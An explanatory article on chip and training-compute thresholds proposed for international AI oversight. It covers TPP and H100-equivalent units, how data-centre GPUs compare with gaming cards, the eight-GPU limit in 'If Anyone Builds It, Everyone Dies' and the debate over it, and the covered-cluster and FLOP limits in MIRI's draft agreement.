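# Chip thresholds for international AI monitoring, and how a cap on frontier accelerators differs from a cap on consumer hardware

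## What a chip threshold counts, and how data-centre chips differ from consumer GPUs

A chip threshold is a quantity of AI computing hardware above which the holder takes on legal duties. Such thresholds appear in proposals for international AI oversight, most of which start from the problem that software is easy to copy and crosses borders unseen, while the machines that train the largest models are big, expensive and few. Current proposals set the threshold as low as eight top-end chips, and the United States already applies its own hardware limits to exports. Some proposals would only require owners to declare their chips and accept inspection, while others would limit how many chips a country may buy.

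Most of the chips in question are graphics processing units, or GPUs. A GPU does many simple calculations in parallel, which suits both drawing scenes in a video game and multiplying the large tables of numbers inside a neural network. Nvidia, the largest designer, sells RTX cards for home computers and data-centre chips, of which the H100 of 2022 is the best known, for racks of servers. The data-centre chips each cost about as much as a new car, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware and produces most public figures on the subject. Policy writers often call the top data-centre chips frontier accelerators.

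### Operations and speed

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip or cluster is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). An H100 performs up to 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers (990 TFLOP/s), or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day at that rate.

A training threshold imposes duties based on the total computation used to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Under a hardware threshold, duties depend on the total processing speed of the chips someone holds, whatever they use them for.

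How much training a set of chips can do depends on how long they run. A thousand H100s at full rated speed would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 117 days, and ten thousand would reach it in about 12. Real runs take longer because chips are idle part of the time while data reaches them. An owner of modest hardware can therefore, in principle, cross a training threshold by running it for long enough. A limit on hardware caps only the amount of training possible in a given period. For example, an owner with no more than 1,000 H100s cannot exceed roughly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year.

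A hardware threshold also applies to owners whose main business isn't large language models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Meta owned roughly a tenth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Outside analysts thought that about half of Meta's chips were being used in mid-2025 to choose posts and advertisements for its users.

### Why chips are easier to count than operations

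Leading chips have few possible sources. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all of them. Three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor, and only one, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest features. Each chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, according to Epoch AI, so a large cluster needs a power connection and cooling plant that are hard to hide.

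Outsiders can estimate chip shipments without inspection powers. Epoch AI does this for its public database, *AI Chip Sales*, using company accounts, press reports and analysts' notes, and most of its 90 per cent confidence intervals span a factor of about two. It was able to check one estimate when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million newer Blackwell chips through October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI had estimated 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell chips from revenue and prices.

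The same researchers are less certain about what the chips are used for. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts the computing power of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, at the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million H100s. The range is wide because the researchers do not know how Google divides its chips between the laboratory, its cloud customers and its other products.

An inspector inside the building would know more than that, but would still face difficulty because a chip multiplies matrices in much the same way whether it trains a model, answers a customer's question or ranks advertisements, and the operator keeps the logs. Counting FLOP also requires rules about what to include. Under *Article II* of a draft treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a training run includes initial training on large datasets, fine-tuning and reinforcement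 learning, and the monitor uses either the 16-bit equivalent of the operations or the raw total, whichever is higher. A developer could dispute any of these choices. The draft uses a separate term, chip-use verification, for methods that would reveal what kind of work a chip is doing.

Chip counts are least reliable when buyers conceal their chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The high end of that range is more than five times the low end, compared with twice for ordinary sales. Counting works well where sellers publish accounts and buyers have no reason to hide their purchases, but an international agreement would also have to deal with buyers who have a reason to hide them.

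### TPP and the H100-equivalent

Because chips differ so much in speed, a threshold needs a common unit. US export rules use Total Processing Performance, or TPP, and the drafters of the treaty took it over with this formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps that a chip can do per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so it counts as two operations, which is why the formula multiplies by 2. The bit length is that of the numbers being multiplied. Some chips can double their speed on suitable data by skipping certain multiplications by zero. Makers often advertise this doubled speed, but TPP uses the "non-sparse" speed, which excludes the gain.

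An H100 does 495 trillion multiply-accumulate steps, or 990 trillion operations, per second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840.

The speed is multiplied by bit length because halving the precision of the numbers roughly doubles the number of operations a chip can do per second. Without this correction, the same chip would look about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the H100's 8-bit speed as 1,979 TFLOP/s, and 1,979 × 8 is 15,832, the same value apart from rounding.

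One H100-equivalent is the speed of one H100, which is 990 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, or a TPP of 15,840. Another chip's value in H100-equivalents is its TPP divided by 15,840. Epoch AI also uses the unit but compares 8-bit speeds, reasoning that the major laboratories now widely use 8-bit numbers for both training and running models. It notes that this choice usually makes no difference to the ratio. On Epoch's figures, a GB200, a Blackwell chip as Nvidia sells it in complete systems, is worth 2.53 H100-equivalents. Dividing the computing power by the units in Epoch AI's *AI chip production* table gives about 0.32 for the older A100 and about 0.15 for the H20, which Nvidia slowed down for the Chinese market.

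A threshold in H100-equivalents limits total computing power, whatever the number of chips. The draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents allows sixteen H100s but only six GB200s, and fewer still of each new generation. Under a limit of sixteen chips, the permitted computing power would grow every time Nvidia released a faster model.

In the If Anyone Builds It draft, 15,840 is both the TPP of one H100 and the combined speed, in TFLOP/s, of sixteen H100s, so the two are easy to confuse. The figures match by coincidence, because the bit length in the TPP formula is also 16.

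### Registration, monitoring, caps and bans

A given number of chips can trigger very different consequences, and people who argue about chip thresholds often have different ones in mind.

Registration means that an owner tells an authority what it holds. A cloud company might file the number, type and address of its H100s with a ministry and hear nothing more. Monitoring adds checks on how the chips are used, which continue for as long as the owner has them. Inspectors might visit the company's data centre to confirm that the chips run only permitted work, while the company goes on serving its customers. A cap limits quantity, so a country with an allowance of 10,000 H100-equivalents can import that many and no more. A ban prohibits something entirely, as when the US government banned sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, before partly relaxing its chip rules later that year.

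Measures also differ in what they apply to. The H20 ban covered sales to one country and did not restrict American buyers. A ban on training runs above a certain size lets owners keep all their chips and use them for anything else. A rule that owners of more than a certain number of chips must accept monitoring does not limit how many they can own, although readers can easily mistake the threshold for a cap. Negotiators can also combine measures, with registration for small holdings, monitoring for larger ones and a ban on particular uses, so the name of an agreement is a poor guide to what it would require of a given owner.

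### A data-centre chip beside a gaming card

How much a chip threshold affects home computers depends on how much data-centre chips differ from consumer hardware. The table compares the H100 and the GB200 with Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card, its RTX PRO 6000 workstation card and an ordinary laptop. Nvidia sells the workstation card to professionals for uses that include AI work.

| Hardware | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Chip-to-chip connection | Power | Price |
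|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,840 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s | 700 W | about $25,000 |
| GB200 (per GPU) | about 40,000 | 186 GB | 8 TB/s | 1,800 GB/s | 1,200 W | $33,000–42,000 |
| RTX 5090 | about 6,700 | 32 GB | 1.79 TB/s | 128 GB/s (motherboard slot) | 575 W | $1,999 at launch |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | about 8,000 | 96 GB | 1.79 TB/s | 128 GB/s (motherboard slot) | 600 W | about $8,500 |
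| Laptop | about 320 | 16 GB | about 0.14 TB/s | none | about 30 W | about $1,000 |

The prices of the two data-centre chips are Epoch AI's estimates of what buyers pay. The GB200's TPP is calculated from the ratio of 2.53. The speeds, memory and power of the Nvidia cards are Nvidia's own ratings, rounded. The laptop just meets the minimum Microsoft set in 2024 for its AI-ready PCs, which is 16 GB of memory and a processor that performs 40 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its other entries are typical values. The GB200's successor, the GB300, overtook it in sales in late 2025 and has about 100 GB more memory.

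The RTX 5090's entry shows why the "non-sparse" condition matters. Nvidia advertises the card at 3,352 trillion operations per second, a 4-bit figure that includes the speedup from skipping zeros. Without that speedup the figure is half as large, 1,676, and multiplying it by the 4-bit length gives a TPP of about 6,700.

On that measure, a gaming card runs at about 42 per cent of the speed of an H100, while it would take about fifty of the laptops to match one. The card comes this close because Nvidia designs both chips and gives them the same type of circuit for multiplying matrices, called a tensor core. Games use these circuits too, to sharpen images and fill in frames. The gap is somewhat wider in training, where developers commonly have the chip multiply in 16 bits and keep the running total in 32. Nvidia's gaming cards run at half rate in that mode, so the RTX 5090 reaches about 210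 TFLOP/s. The H100 reaches 990, or 4.7 times the RTX 5090's speed, and a GB200 reaches about 12 times the RTX 5090's speed. The rule of thumb that a top gaming card is within a factor of ten of a data-centre chip therefore holds for the H100, but no longer holds for Nvidia's newer chips in training.

Raw speed still overstates how useful the card is for training a large model, partly because it leaves out memory. In a common set-up, each parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up a model) takes about 16 bytes during training: two for the parameter, two for its gradient (the direction in which the next step should move it) and twelve for a more precise copy and the running averages that the training algorithm keeps. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs 1,600 GB before it processes any text. Holding that much takes 20 H100s, 9 GB200s or 50 RTX 5090s.

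The fifty cards would also have to work as one machine, and this is where they fall furthest behind. When a model is split across many chips, the chips must exchange intermediate results repeatedly during every training step. H100s in the same server do this at 900 GB/s, and Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks connect 72 Blackwell chips at twice that rate. An RTX 5090 can exchange data only through its motherboard slot, at a seventh of the H100's speed and a fourteenth of the GB200's. A typical home computer has room for one such card, perhaps two, and connecting more requires a network cable, which is slower still.

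The H100 and the RTX 5090 differ less in memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch numbers from its own memory, than in speed. The RTX 5090 has just over half the H100's bandwidth but less than half its speed, so the gaming card has more bandwidth relative to its speed. The laptop has much less bandwidth, about a twenty-fifth of the H100's.

What AI companies buy also suggests that speed is not all that matters to them. At its launch price, the RTX 5090 cost about $0.30 per unit of TPP, while an H100 costs about $1.58. AI companies have still bought data-centre chips by the million, although gaming cards would provide the same TPP for about a fifth of the price. Nvidia's licence terms restrict the use of its gaming drivers in data centres, which explains some of this preference, but hardly a fivefold difference in price.

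Raw speed is an incomplete measure even among data-centre chips. The H200 has nearly the same specifications as the H100 but has 141 GB of memory instead of 80. Epoch has built an index for running models, rather than training them, that also includes memory, bandwidth and the links between chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026) found that, on this index, the capacity of the world's AI chips for agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold. The Russian-language report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) adds that a GB300 scores eight times as high as an H200 on the index, a much larger lead than it has in peak 8-bit speed. These figures are modelled, and when Epoch checked the index against one real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half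 the throughput the index implied. Part of the GB300's lead also comes from raw speed, which TPP already counts, since a Blackwell chip is worth about 2.5 H100-equivalents and an H200 about one. Per H100-equivalent, the GB300 still scores about three times as high as the H200, or about 1.6 times if its score is halved to match the test, and a TPP threshold does not count this remaining difference.

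### How much AI computing power exists

Epoch AI estimates that chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power by the end of 2025, up from about 16 million at the end of September and 12 million at the end of June. Not all of it was running, because new chips take weeks or months to install. If installation took one quarter, about 16 million would have been running at the end of the year. OpenAI used around 1.7 million of these, and the five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory) together probably had less than half of the total.

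The stock would have reached about 31 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026 if the 12 million of mid-2025 grew 2.6-fold, the growth in raw speed that Li reports for that year. This is an extrapolation from two rounded figures. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) reports that the amount added each quarter has been growing by about 2.5 times a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate from customs data that some 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

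Epoch also puts the number of AI chips shipped by late 2025 at roughly 20 million. That figure counts physical chips, whereas the 20 million in the totals above measures computing power. The two happen to agree because the many chips weaker than an H100 offset the stronger Blackwells. The totals also exclude gaming cards, which some people use for AI, so they cover the data-centre stock and not all the hardware that could run a model.

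The proposed thresholds are very low relative to a stock of this size. Twenty million H100-equivalents would make 1.25 million clusters of 16. If all the chips could work together at full rated speed, they would pass the European Union's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in under nine minutes.

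## The eight-GPU line in "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

The lowest of these thresholds comes from the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, and Soares is its president. The two argue that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would kill everyone on Earth regardless of who built it. They want governments to agree on a worldwide halt to work towards superintelligence, which would include a limit on unmonitored chips.

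### What Yudkowsky and Soares propose

The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answers "Yes" to the objection that the book advocates control over how many advanced AI chips individuals can own. It says something would be lost if it became "illegal for individuals to own more than (say) eight unmonitored H100 GPUs from 2024".

Most importantly, the limit applies only to "unmonitored" GPUs. Under this wording, it would be illegal to keep nine H100s outside the monitoring system, but an owner inside the system could have thousands. The limit is also specific to the H100, the standard data-centre chip in 2024, and "(say)" marks the number eight as an example.

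The authors set the limit as a number of chips and give no rule for converting newer models. If regulators expressed the limit as computing speed, as the draft treaty on the same website does, it would be 8 H100-equivalents. Exceeding it would take four GB200s, or nineteen RTX 5090 gaming cards if gaming cards counted at all.

### One server

A standard AI server has eight GPUs. The draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, refers to "eight-way H100 HGX servers" (HGX is Nvidia's name for this type of machine), and TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Hopper* gives the same number for the generation after the H100. An owner could therefore keep one full server without monitoring, but buying a second would put them over the eight-GPU line.

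Yudkowsky and Soares price nine H100s at $270,000 or more, or at least $30,000 each. At Epoch AI's estimate of about $25,000 per chip, nine would cost about $225,000. Eight H100s draw 5.6 kilowatts at full load, excluding the rest of the server, while an ordinary American wall socket supplies less than 2 kilowatts. A hobbyist who could afford the chips would still need new wiring and serious cooling.

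The treaty's drafters remark that individuals rarely own sets of sixteen H100s, and the same is probably true of nine. The typical owner of one or two eight-GPU servers is a start-up, a university department or a small cloud company, so most people declaring chips would be doing so for an organisation.

When someone rents an eight-GPU server, the cloud company that owns the chips would have to accept the monitoring, and inspectors could restrict what its customers run.

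### Why they set the line so low

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody knows how large a data centre can be before it becomes risky, and that people would lose too little under a low limit to justify finding out. They don't claim that nine H100s are dangerous. In their view, a limit set too low would mean that a few people make less progress on interesting projects, while one set too high would mean that everyone dies.

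This is an argument about expected costs. Let p be the amount by which a lower limit reduces the chance of extinction, D the loss if extinction happens, and C the cost of the work that the lower limit obstructs. The lower limit is better whenever

p × D > C

A one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of human extinction would save about 8,000 lives in expectation, counting only the roughly 8 billion people alive today, and very few hobby projects do that much good.

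The inequality doesn't produce the number eight, however. By the same reasoning, a limit of four chips would be better than eight, and one better than four, as long as each reduction removed a little more risk. The authors can stop at eight only if they think the remaining risk there is negligible, and a note to the draft treaty describes eight as the book's "clearly-safe limit". They are therefore confident that eight is safe, but the danger could begin at a far higher number.

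The eight-GPU limit is far below the computing power now used to train frontier models. Eight H100s running at full rated speed would need about forty years to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The book's online appendix, *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, puts the hardware for a cutting-edge model at more than 100,000 chips, over 12,000 times the limit.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect that margin to shrink. Even under a ban on building new large language models, people could study the existing ones and use what they learn to design more efficient algorithms. If training became ten times as efficient, eight H100s could do in four years what now takes them forty. This is why they pair the chip limit with a ban on research and don't regard monitoring as a permanent solution. On the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, they answer "No" to whether a monitoring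 regime can last forever, because humanity will eventually need some other way out.

Critics can accept the inequality and still reject the limit because they would put different values into it. In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier calls the chip proposals "draconian" and traces them to a specific set of beliefs, including that a single AI will improve its own code so quickly that the amount of hardware available to it hardly matters. Someone who expects slower progress, with several competing systems and time to correct mistakes, will think that a limit of eight removes much less risk than the authors suppose. Collier also reports that mainstream AI safety organisations consider MIRI's policies impossible to implement and ruinous for the world economy if implemented, which would make C very large. But most of that cost comes from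 halting AI development, and requiring the owners of a few servers to register them would cost far less.

### The exchange over MacAskill's review

The best-documented misreading of the proposal comes from an argument among people who know the subject well. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of the effective altruism movement, criticised the book in a review on X. He called the risk of AI takeover "enormously important" but objected to the book's demand that it become illegal for AI companies to charge ahead as they have been doing. He thought this was extremely unlikely, could do harm by giving others time to catch up with the leading companies, and distracted from more practical measures. This part of his review does not mention a number of GPUs.

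In *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Rob Bensinger, who works in communications at MIRI, interpreted MacAskill as rejecting almost any government restriction on the race to superintelligence, including the monitoring of computing power. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum that carries the reply, thought Bensinger had read too much into one paragraph. He guessed that MacAskill meant only that it was unrealistic to ban advanced AI worldwide with crude tools such as "banning anyone from having more than 8 GPUs".

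The short version of the proposal was thus one person's guess at what another person had in mind. A commenter in the thread called it a straw man and predicted that the misunderstanding would be common. They quoted the book's phrase, "eight of the most advanced GPUs from 2024", and explained that this was a possible threshold for international monitoring to begin. They also said the phrase "more than 8 GPUs" was confusing because people would think of consumer hardware.

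The commenter's correction is right about monitoring but milder than the proposal. The commenter says the world "starts caring" at that point about how the owner uses the chips, but Yudkowsky and Soares use the word "illegal". An owner who refused monitoring would break the law by keeping the ninth chip, even without using it.

MacAskill later joined the thread and said that he "definitely" disagreed with the claim that he opposed compute monitoring, since he liked society to have more options. He also posted a summary of the book that included monitoring under a treaty. He had asked a language model to write the summary to try to keep his own biases out of it. He and the authors agreed on monitoring, but he disagreed with their certainty of disaster and their demand for an immediate global halt.

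Readers understandably picture gaming cards, since most people who have heard of a GPU know it as the part of a computer that runs games, and Nvidia uses the word for both gaming cards and data-centre accelerators. The number adds to the confusion. Until the cryptocurrency Ethereum ended mining in 2022, hobbyists commonly ran six or more gaming cards at home to earn it, so "more than eight GPUs" can sound like a home mining setup. Even eight RTX 5090s, which are much faster than anything those miners had, add up to only 3.4 H100-equivalents.

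### The comparison with consumer CPUs

The commenter who had complained of a straw man quoted the online appendix to show how far the proposal was from home computing. Yudkowsky and Soares write there that chips like the H100 are typically "tens to thousands of times" better at AI work than "standard computers (consumer CPUs)". A CPU is the general-purpose processor that runs most of a computer's programs. The authors use the comparison to support their claim that tracking AI chips would have few side effects.

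Another commenter replied that the comparison made no sense because consumer GPUs are the home hardware closest to an H100, so a restriction on AI chips would affect them first. The commenter also doubted that an H100 was thousands of times better than a consumer GPU.

Someone who had helped write the passage conceded in reply that consumer GPUs might be the better comparison. The contributor said the gap between an H100 and the best consumer GPU was certainly not a thousandfold and "probably isn't even 10x", which the RTX 5090's figures support. The contributor added that Nvidia also sells desktop GPUs for AI work, often within a factor of three of the data-centre chips on most measures, and expected the treaty to classify these as AI chips and control them. The RTX PRO 6000 workstation card is one such GPU.

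The contributor still defended comparing the H100 with ordinary computers, because the aim was to estimate how much a treaty would burden the public. The contributor thought banning top consumer GPUs would be "not so bad", whereas banning laptops would be very burdensome or impossible. The contributor guessed that an H100 was 3 to 300 times better than most consumer laptops at AI tasks, but knew of no good published work covering many different machines. The laptop in the earlier table falls well within that range. Even for laptops, the CPU is a poor measure, because most of a laptop's computing power is in its graphics processor.

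One participant erred in the opposite direction, claiming that the H100 and the RTX 5080 gaming card had about the same speed, roughly 50 TFLOP/s, and differed mainly in memory. That is roughly true for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which does not use the tensor cores. But the H100 is several times faster in the lower-precision arithmetic that AI developers use, as the participant soon noted in a correction.

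The contributor said the appendix now had a clearer footnote on the claim's source. The text still makes the comparison with consumer CPUs.

The correction changes why the proposal would spare most home users. If AI chips were a thousand times faster than home hardware, regulators could tell the two apart by speed alone. Because the gap is less than tenfold, home users are safe mainly because the limit is eight H100s and hardly anyone has that much computing power at home. How officials define an AI chip also matters. The contributor said that the drafters had left most such questions to a future technical body, and that their own views on them were weakly held.

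### How the proposal changes in the retelling

Published summaries of the limit differ in which of its conditions they keep.

| Version | Which GPUs | Does it exempt monitored chips? |
|---|---|---|
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (website) | H100s "from 2024" | Yes |
| Collier | The most powerful available in 2024 | Yes |
| Reason | "State-of-the-art" | Yes |
| Habryka's guess at MacAskill's view | Any | No |

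Collier and *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, are both hostile to the book's argument, and both include the exemption for monitored chips when they describe the limit. The Reason article leaves out the year the book uses to define the chips, which makes the limit looser than the authors intended. Eight state-of-the-art chips today could be eight GB200s, equivalent to about 20 H100s.

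Habryka's version leaves out the type of chip, so a reader who takes "GPU" to mean a gaming card will wrongly conclude that the authors want to count the cards in people's homes. Regulators might well count a stack of AI workstation cards in someone's home, though.

His version also turns a condition into a ban on owning more than eight GPUs. The owner of a ninth would have to give it up, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares would let the owner keep it under inspection. A university with three eight-GPU servers would lose two of them under his version but could register and keep all three under theirs.

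A third confusion, even among sympathetic readers, is between possessing chips and using them. A reader convinced by the book asked in *Looking for a Ray of Hope in IABIED* how anyone could make progress on AI safety without advanced chips, and whether people could still use GPUs under multinational monitoring. The website's notes on the draft treaty, *Article V Chip Consolidation*, partly answer this. Large data centres could stay in private hands, but inspectors would make sure they did only non-AI work or permitted AI work, such as running old models. The owner of a thousand monitored H100s could therefore keep them all but not train a new frontier model. Someone with a single H100 could own it without monitoring, but would still have to obey the ban on research.

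### What the critics have right

Yudkowsky and Soares want to limit what private individuals may own, as their critics say. They accept that description, say that it gives them no joy, and add, "We also advocate a research ban." Reason's summary that they would "criminalize AI research" is blunt but close to the text. In the appendix, they discuss making it illegal to publish certain AI research or carry out various AI experiments, with export controls on sharing the results.

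Yudkowsky and Soares don't present the eight-GPU limit as permanent. They warn in the appendix that better algorithms will make "smaller and smaller numbers of AI chips" dangerous, and that if governments wait too long, the remaining plans will restrict personal freedom more. By their reasoning, the limit ought to fall as algorithms improve. Top gaming cards are already fairly close to an H100 in raw speed, so a low enough limit would eventually apply to people who own several of them.

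The research ban could affect home users sooner than the chip limit would. The draft treaty's list of restricted research includes training methods "optimized for use on widely available or consumer hardware", and the treaty's international agency would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under supervision. A programmer who found a better way to train models on a single gaming card could fall under that rule, even though one card is far below any chip threshold.

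## The draft agreement that sets the line at 16 H100-equivalents

Four of Yudkowsky and Soares's colleagues at MIRI have since written a full legal text that sets the limit at 16 H100-equivalents, twice the book's eight GPUs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition of countries in halting progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. MIRI's Technical Governance Team, to which all four belong, released the draft in November 2025. In July 2026 Scher and colleagues published a conference version with the same chip limit and the same main limits on training.

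Much of the text matches the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website. That treaty relies on a new international agency, while Scher and colleagues put an Executive Council in charge. The United States and China would be the council's only initial members, and each would have a veto. Under the council, a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections, keep the register of chips and propose changes to the limits.

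### What makes a covered chip cluster

The chip limit applies to a "covered chip cluster", a set of AI chips with a combined speed above 16 H100-equivalents. In total processing performance (TPP), the limit is 16 × 15,840, or 253,440. A set of 16 H100s is exactly at the limit and so is not covered, but adding a seventeenth makes the whole set covered.

Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between their separate machines exceeds 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together on a job over a network. Under the first condition, an owner with twenty H100s in one room can't avoid monitoring by not networking them.

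The draft agreement uses 25 gigabits per second because that is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so two offices with ordinary broadband would not accidentally count as one cluster. It is still very slow for AI hardware, since H100s in the same server exchange data 288 times as fast.

The rule on joint work covers chips connected by slower links. Suppose two companies in different cities own ten H100s each. Neither has a covered cluster on its own, but if they train a model together over the internet, their twenty chips count as one covered cluster.

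MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) adds a memory limit by extending the definition to any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in sixteen H100s. The team was worried that someone could spread an illegal training run over many small sites, each just under the limit on computing speed. Limiting the memory at each site would force such a run to use more sites, which would make it easier to notice.

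None of these numbers is fixed. The head of the technical body could immediately change the size that defines a covered cluster if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it.

### The three training thresholds

The agreement also limits training directly, whatever hardware a developer uses.

| Size of the training run | Rule |
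|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Above 10²² FLOP | Report in advance, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, for further training of an existing model | Prohibited |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

A developer planning a training run of 5 × 10²² FLOP would have to disclose the training code, the training data and an estimate of the run's total computation. American and Chinese inspectors, both on site, would have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model or order a pause. The body could also make exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even for runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

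The limit of 10²³ FLOP deals with models that already exist. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published the parameters, or weights, of many of these models, so anyone can download and run them. The drafters think it is too late to stop people using these models but still possible to stop people making large changes to them through further training, which the agreement calls post-training.

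The ban at 10²⁴ FLOP is strict by current standards. It is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about four times as much computation to train. A run at the limit would cost around a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. The team would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can measure a model's abilities until after training, when it may be too late to contain it. The agreement limits computation instead because developers can estimate it before they start.

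### How the chip limit supports the training limits

The time a training run takes depends on the number of chips N, the speed of each chip s, and the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice, u:

time = FLOP ÷ (N × s × u)

Scher and colleagues assume that an owner trains with 8-bit numbers and achieves half the rated speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. On those assumptions, sixteen H100s achieve about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

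| Limit | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 7.3 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | 73 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years |

An owner just under the chip limit could therefore pass the 10²² FLOP threshold in about a week. The owner would be legally required to report the training run, but inspectors would not be monitoring the chips. The drafters accept this because they think training on that scale has so far been harmless. They rely on the chip limit mainly to make a secret run of 10²⁴ FLOP impractical, since few developers would wait two years for one model.

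The chip limit gives much less protection against post-training. Someone with sixteen unmonitored H100s could reach the ban's 10²³ FLOP threshold in about ten weeks, starting from a downloaded model far more capable than anything they could train from scratch.

The times also depend on arithmetic precision. They would double with 16-bit numbers, while a cluster at the limit could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a year with 4-bit numbers, which Nvidia's Blackwell chips can handle. The draft agreement counts each low-precision operation in full, so a developer using 4-bit numbers would reach the legal limit sooner, though each operation may contribute less to the model.

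### What happens to an owner above the limit

A start-up with three eight-GPU H100 servers in its office would have a covered cluster under the draft agreement, because the drafters give three such servers in one building as an example.

The start-up would first have to declare its chips. Each government would have 120 days from the start of the agreement to find and register all the covered clusters on its territory. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Governments would update it at least every 90 days. The start-up couldn't avoid registration by moving one server to another building, because the agreement prohibits splitting clusters to escape the rules.

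The chips would then have to be kept in a monitored facility. A large data centre could stay where it is, but a small owner might have to move its chips into someone else's data centre and use them remotely. Inspectors would need to be able to reach every site, for instance within twelve hours from an international airport, and the technical body could demand fewer sites if there were too many to monitor. Scher and colleagues don't think moving would be very burdensome, because many companies already rent computing power this way. Moving would matter more to a hospital or law firm that bought its own servers to keep confidential data in the building.

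As under the book's treaty, the start-up would still own its chips and could use them for non-AI work and existing models. It could also train new models within the limits described above. At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access. If they could not verify how a facility was using its chips, the facility would have to shut down, according to MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026.

Selling or moving the chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified that it had been destroyed, and the owner could not sell its parts without permission.

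The agreement would allow continued private ownership, but Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government might consolidate clusters through eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes in return for compensation. An American owner who refused to move a small cluster could therefore lose it.

### The limit in current hardware

The table converts the limit into other hardware, using the same speeds and memory sizes as the earlier comparison. It adds the B200, the Blackwell chip that Nvidia sells in standard eight-GPU servers, which Nvidia rates at about 2,250 TFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and 180 GB of memory. An owner can have up to the lower of the two chip counts without monitoring.

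| Hardware | H100-equivalents each | Most allowed by speed | Most allowed by memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| H200 | about 1 | 16 | 9 |
| B200 | 2.27 | 7 | 7 |
| GB200 (per GPU) | 2.53 | 6 | 6 |
| RTX 5090 | 0.42 | 37 | 40 |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | 0.5 | 31 | 13 |
| Laptop | 0.02 | 792 | 80 |

A current AI server with eight B200s is equivalent to about 18 H100s, so it exceeds the limit by itself. A university could keep two H100 servers without monitoring but would have to declare one B200 server. MIRI's summary compares the limit to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Many such laboratories would exceed the limit the next time they replaced their equipment, even if they bought fewer chips.

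The memory rule matters most for chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed. Two eight-GPU H200 servers are roughly at the speed limit but have 2,256 GB of memory, well over what the new rule allows. The GB300, which has about 100 GB more memory than the GB200, would reach the memory limit at five chips.

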